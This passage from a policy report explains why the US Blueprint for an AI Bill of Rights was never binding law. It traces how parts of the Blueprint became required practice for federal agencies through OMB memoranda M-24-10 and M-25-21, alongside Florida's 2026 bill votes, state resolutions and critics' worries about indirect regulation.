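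A February committee amendment from the Florida Senate (2026) begins its list with "Residents are entitled to certain rights," including the right to know whether they are communicating with a human being or an AI system. The Blueprint uses "should" instead because OSTP, unlike a legislature, could not create entitlements by statute.

Florida's bill did not become law either. The state senate passed it by 35 votes to 2 on 4 March 2026, but it died in the house of representatives on 13 March (Florida Senate, official bill history, 2026). Senator Jason Brodeur refiled it for a special session, and the senate passed it again by 37 to 1 on 28 April (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). It failed in the house the next day (BillSponsor, *Florida Senate Bill 2*, 2026).

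Headlines about these votes were accurate in Florida but misleading elsewhere. The Florida Channel's *4/28/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) announced that the "Senate Passes 'AI Bill of Rights,'" which someone reading a search result could take to mean the US Senate. A campaign group, The Alliance for Secure AI, added a third document with the same name. *The AI Bill of Rights* (2026), its briefing for Florida legislators, lists six rights that "every Floridian deserves" and says this framework "is not new law in itself."

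It is unclear whether anyone has mistaken the Florida bill for the Blueprint. The Florida votes cannot explain the errors from 2022 to 2025 because the votes came later. They could well cause new errors, since a person who now says that "the AI Bill of Rights passed the Senate" may be remembering the Florida Senate's vote.

### How common the belief is

Examples like IT World Canada's "draft law" show that the error occurs, but not how common it is, because anyone who looks for mistakes will find some and correct descriptions attract less notice. Counting the examples would not help much either. IT World Canada and Tech Newsday published the same text, so their two headlines represent a single mistake, while one sentence in a popular encyclopedia may reach more people than a dozen journal articles.

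What people write is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. Venkatasubramanian put his name to a paper about "regulatory guidelines" even though he had worked on the Blueprint himself. A person could also read CNN's accurate report and remember a few years later only that the White House had released an AI Bill of Rights.

Researchers could measure the belief directly by surveying a representative sample of Americans on whether a federal AI bill of rights is in force, was once in force or never was, with "don't know" as an option. Asking the same question about an invented document would help, because some respondents will claim to recognize any official-sounding name. The survey could also include a question on whether companies must already offer a human alternative to an automated decision, since someone may believe this right exists without having heard of the Blueprint.

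Surveys of opinion about AI policy do not show what respondents believe the law already requires. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, for example, draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, when the Blueprint was new, but a respondent might have favored stronger rules because they knew that few existed, or opposed them because they believed the Blueprint already provided them. Without a survey about existing law, nobody can say whether the mistaken belief is widespread or confined to a few careless sentences.

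## What government bodies did with the Blueprint

The Blueprint had no legal force, and it had little visible effect on federal departments in its first year. But from 2024, federal agencies had to follow some of its practices, because President Biden had told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write instructions that drew on them.

### Agency actions announced in October 2022

The White House's launch-day fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability*, lists agency actions that "advance the Blueprint." Each agency was using its own powers or only promising to act, but a reader could mistake these actions for enforcement of the Blueprint.

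Some of the actions applied laws already in force. In May 2022, five months before the Blueprint came out, the EEOC and the Justice Department had explained how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring algorithms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had also confirmed that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when they use a complex algorithm. That duty closely resembles the Blueprint's principle of notice and explanation, but it came from federal anti-discrimination law.

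The health department had proposed a rule to prohibit discrimination by algorithms that certain health programs use in clinical decisions, and the Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance under its own statute. Neither effort had produced a binding rule yet.

The rest were mostly guidance, research and promises. The housing department would publish guidance on tenant-screening algorithms, and the Education Department would make recommendations on AI in teaching by early 2023. The administration also said it would develop policies for how federal agencies buy and use AI. That promise was vague, but parts of the Blueprint later became binding through such policies.

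*The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, which Alex Engler wrote for Brookings a month after the launch, found real progress toward regulating AI sector by sector. But Engler thought that worker surveillance, access to education and most police uses of AI had received too little attention. The Blueprint's principles applied to all of these areas, so the gaps suggest that agencies' own powers and priorities mattered more than the white paper.

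### The first year in 15 departments

In October 2023, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold began searching the public records of the 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence. Their paper *Who Followed the Blueprint?* (2024) found that only five had mentioned it by name in any public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. The launch-day fact sheet had already included the Labor Department's explainer on what the Blueprint meant for workers.

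They also counted 12 departments, including those five, that had done work in line with at least one of the principles since October 2022. (They named only Interior and Transportation as exceptions, which would leave 13, so the count may be off by one.) Much of this work had started before the Blueprint came out, so the count does not by itself show wide adoption. The Defense Department announced in 2018 that it would develop AI principles, and an advisory board proposed five the following year. The health department published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a handbook on trustworthy AI that September. The Energy Department released its guide to managing AI risks two months before the Blueprint.

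Some of the later work also had other causes. The Treasury appointed a "Responsible AI Official" under a plan to comply with Executive Order 13960, President Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI, although the appointment came in December 2022, soon after the Blueprint. The researchers thought that such orders, and public concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, had probably influenced departments more than the Blueprint did.

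The Education Department's May 2023 report on AI in teaching recommended keeping humans involved, protecting privacy and reducing bias. The White House had promised such recommendations as a way to advance the Blueprint, but officials had evidently planned the work before the Blueprint came out, so the promise is weak evidence that the Blueprint led to the report.

Government bodies may also have influenced the Blueprint. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Nelson (2023) said in *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch* that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP developed the Blueprint and that OSTP had contributed to the framework. Similar wording in the two documents therefore doesn't show which office had the idea first.

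Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments seemed "limited to non-existent." They read public documents and did not interview officials, so they could have missed some influence, such as a project manager using the Blueprint as a checklist without mentioning it. They also left out independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, and did not systematically review the offices within each department.

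Even so, the silence of ten departments is strong evidence that the Blueprint was not law. The Treasury published a "consistency plan" for Executive Order 13960 because it had to show how it would comply. If the Blueprint had been binding, similar plans for it should have been easy to find.

### How "should" became "must"

Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quoted Khari Johnson of *Wired*, who predicted that the Blueprint would change how algorithms are used only if it steered how agencies acquire and deploy AI or helped people ask tough questions. The Blueprint was still not binding a year later, when a group of Democratic lawmakers asked the White House to make it so through the coming executive order, according to The New American's *Democrats Seek to Make "AI Bill of Rights" Binding*.

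President Biden granted part of that request. In section 10.1(b) of the 2023 order, the White House gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI. The guidance had to set "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect people's rights or safety. It also had to include, "where appropriate," six practices "derived from OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and from NIST's framework:

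- consulting the public;
- assessing the quality of data;
- assessing and reducing disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination;
- giving notice that AI is in use;
- monitoring AI after deployment;
- offering human consideration and remedies for decisions that go against someone.

This was an instruction to OMB, which still had to decide what agencies must do. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and received more than 200 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB issued the final version, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days.

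The memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), required agencies to follow minimum practices when using "safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to important services. Software that helps decide who gets a benefit would normally qualify. The memorandum did not cover national security systems, and its minimum practices did not apply to intelligence agencies.

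Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time. An agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days.

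*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares OMB's text with the Blueprint and shows that much of the wording came from the Blueprint. OSTP had written that systems "should undergo extensive testing before deployment," and OMB wrote that agencies "must conduct adequate testing." Both documents say that testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available." Both also call for "timely human consideration" through a "fallback and escalation system" when someone contests a result.

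Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she knows the history firsthand but also has an interest in showing that her work mattered. The matching sentences are good evidence regardless, since anyone can check them.

Friedler and Selbst argue that OMB also took its general approach from the Blueprint. NIST's framework lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so one that tolerates a lot of risk could follow it and change very little. OMB instead named the harms that agencies had to manage, and its list closely follows OSTP's.

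The Blueprint itself remained optional. The section on minimum practices in OMB's memorandum listed it only as one of several places where agencies were "encouraged" to look for additional practices. An agency that skipped the required testing would have violated the memorandum, but it could have ignored everything in the Blueprint that OMB had not adopted.

### What the Trump administration kept

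M-24-10 remained in effect for more than two months after the 2023 order was revoked, until OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. OMB still had to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI because statutes from 2020 and 2022 required it.

In its announcement, the White House (2025) quoted an OMB official, Greg Barbaccia, who blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes." OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) nevertheless kept many of the minimum practices. It combined the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies 365 days to document their compliance. Agencies still had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. Chief AI Officers could still grant waivers, and OMB added an exemption for small, temporary pilots.

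| Blueprint principle | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Test in real-world conditions, evaluate independently and monitor | Test before use, review the impact assessment independently and monitor |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Look for significant disparities between groups; reduce unlawful discrimination and "harmful bias" | Look for harmful effects, including possible violations of civil rights law |
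| Data privacy | No separate practice | Cover effects on privacy in the impact assessment |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No requirement to notify them individually |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Offer human review, and an opt-out where practicable | Offer human review and appeal when appropriate; no general opt-out |

The largest losses were individual notice and the opt-out, two of the protections most visible to the public. OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias." Friedler and Selbst think OMB was probably weakening the protections against discrimination deliberately, but they acknowledge that the reason for some other cuts is unclear. The new memorandum has about 9,700 words, down from 14,700, and OMB may have cut some passages simply to shorten it.

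They attribute the continuity partly to practical need. Agencies use AI for tasks as different as detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and a broad principle such as "safe and effective" doesn't tell an official what to do. OMB needed instructions specific enough to follow but general enough for every agency. Executive Order 13960, which neither president revoked, also gave both administrations principles they could use. The Federation of American Scientists similarly found shared elements in the two memoranda but described the newer approach as "more flexible" and "agency-driven."

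### Who had to comply

Both memoranda imposed duties on federal agencies, and OMB expressly left out the rules that agencies make for AI outside government. A private bank or employer therefore had no duties under either one. Companies that sold AI to the government could be affected through their contracts. OMB's *M-24-18* (2024), a separate memorandum on buying AI, directed agencies to ensure their purchases met the requirements of M-24-10. This resembles the use of federal purchasing power that Lander and Nelson suggested in 2021. A vendor could avoid such terms by not selling to the government.

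Neither memorandum gave individuals a right to sue. For example, if an agency used AI to flag a man's benefit claim as fraudulent in early 2025, M-24-10 generally required the agency to tell him that AI had led to the decision and how to contact someone about it. If the agency failed to tell him, he could complain to it or ask OMB to intervene, but he could not sue under the memorandum. He might still have had a case under the benefits statute or the Constitution.

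Enforcement therefore depended on the administration, and compliance varied. Friedler and Selbst compared what two departments reported for 2024. Veterans Affairs listed 145 uses of AI that affected rights or safety. It got extensions for almost all of them but assessed the risks of the others carefully. The Justice Department listed 140 such uses and requested no extensions. For every deployed use that it had to assess, it gave the key risks as "None," even for biometric systems and the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, which has well-known problems with false alarms. Although the duty was binding, an agency could apparently complete the paperwork without doing much of what was required.

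### Why both accounts can be right

The finding that departments mostly ignored the Blueprint is compatible with evidence that it shaped government-wide requirements. Lage and colleagues studied the Blueprint's first year, before M-24-10 existed, and looked for departments acting on their own initiative. Friedler and Selbst mainly studied what happened after October 2023, when the president told OMB to draw on the Blueprint. OMB is part of the president's executive office and was not among the 15 departments Lage and colleagues studied, so their study would not have covered its work on the draft.

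The two papers differ more on the 2023 order. Lage and colleagues thought the order had drawn attention away from the Blueprint. It probably did, but section 10.1(b) also gave some of the Blueprint's practices a force they had lacked. By 2024 an official could be following those practices without having read the Blueprint.

### State legislatures

Two state legislatures also took up the Blueprint in 2023. California adopted Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, which expressed the legislature's commitment to the Blueprint's principles but imposed no duties on companies. Connecticut passed a statute, Public Act 23-16, which created a working group to assess the Blueprint and make recommendations, including on a possible Connecticut AI bill of rights. The statute did not turn the Blueprint's five principles into state law.

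### Guidance as indirect regulation

Some critics worried that the Blueprint would pressure companies even though nobody could enforce it. A company's lawyers might treat a White House document as a preview of what regulators will demand, and so advise against releasing a product. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe 'conflicting definitions' in NIST AI framework* reported that experts feared a "chilling effect" from vague frameworks. One expert, speaking anonymously, said the Blueprint failed to distinguish companies that create AI from those that deploy it, which could matter for legal liability.

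Two Republican committee chairmen in the House, Frank Lucas and James Comer, made a narrower complaint in a letter to OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, which ExecutiveGov dates to 19 January 2023. Congress had ordered NIST to write its framework before OSTP published the Blueprint, and the chairmen's main concern was that companies and agencies would not know which document to follow. They wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's framework "on fundamental issues like defining AI," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights*. They also considered NIST's process more rigorous and open.

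The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* (2022) had raised similar objections three months earlier. It called the definition of an automated system "extremely broad" and pointed out that OSTP's only formal request for information had been about biometrics. It also objected to giving outside evaluators, including journalists, unfiltered access to AI systems before anyone had agreed on auditing standards. The Chamber did not claim that its members had to comply with the Blueprint.

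FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin* reported Prabhakar's reply that the two documents "are not contradictory," because the Blueprint does not define AI and covers the broader category of automated systems. This answers the charge of contradiction, but a company trying to follow both still had to work out what each one covered. Nicole Foster, who directed AI policy at Amazon Web Services, agreed that the definitions were inconsistent but told FedScoop she was not sure this had "massive implications," because the Blueprint was non-binding.

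ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House's AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quotes Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, objecting to the whole project. He argued that Americans do not need special laws, regulations or guidelines to protect their civil liberties from algorithms, because existing laws on discrimination and surveillance already apply. OSTP agreed that many existing laws apply but thought they left gaps.

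After the 2023 order, the policy analyst Adam Thierer raised a stronger version of the worry about pressure. Quoted in R Street Institute's *Welcome to the Techlash*, he warned that the order seemed to let agencies gradually turn NIST's voluntary framework and "other amorphous guidelines" into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime." He did not name the Blueprint, but OMB did turn parts of it into requirements for agencies, and some of those requirements reached vendors through contracts. However, OMB did this fairly openly, publishing a draft and allowing a month for public comment.

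The Blueprint may still have made some companies more cautious. FedScoop's two articles report warnings about this but give no example of a company that delayed or withdrew a product because of the Blueprint.
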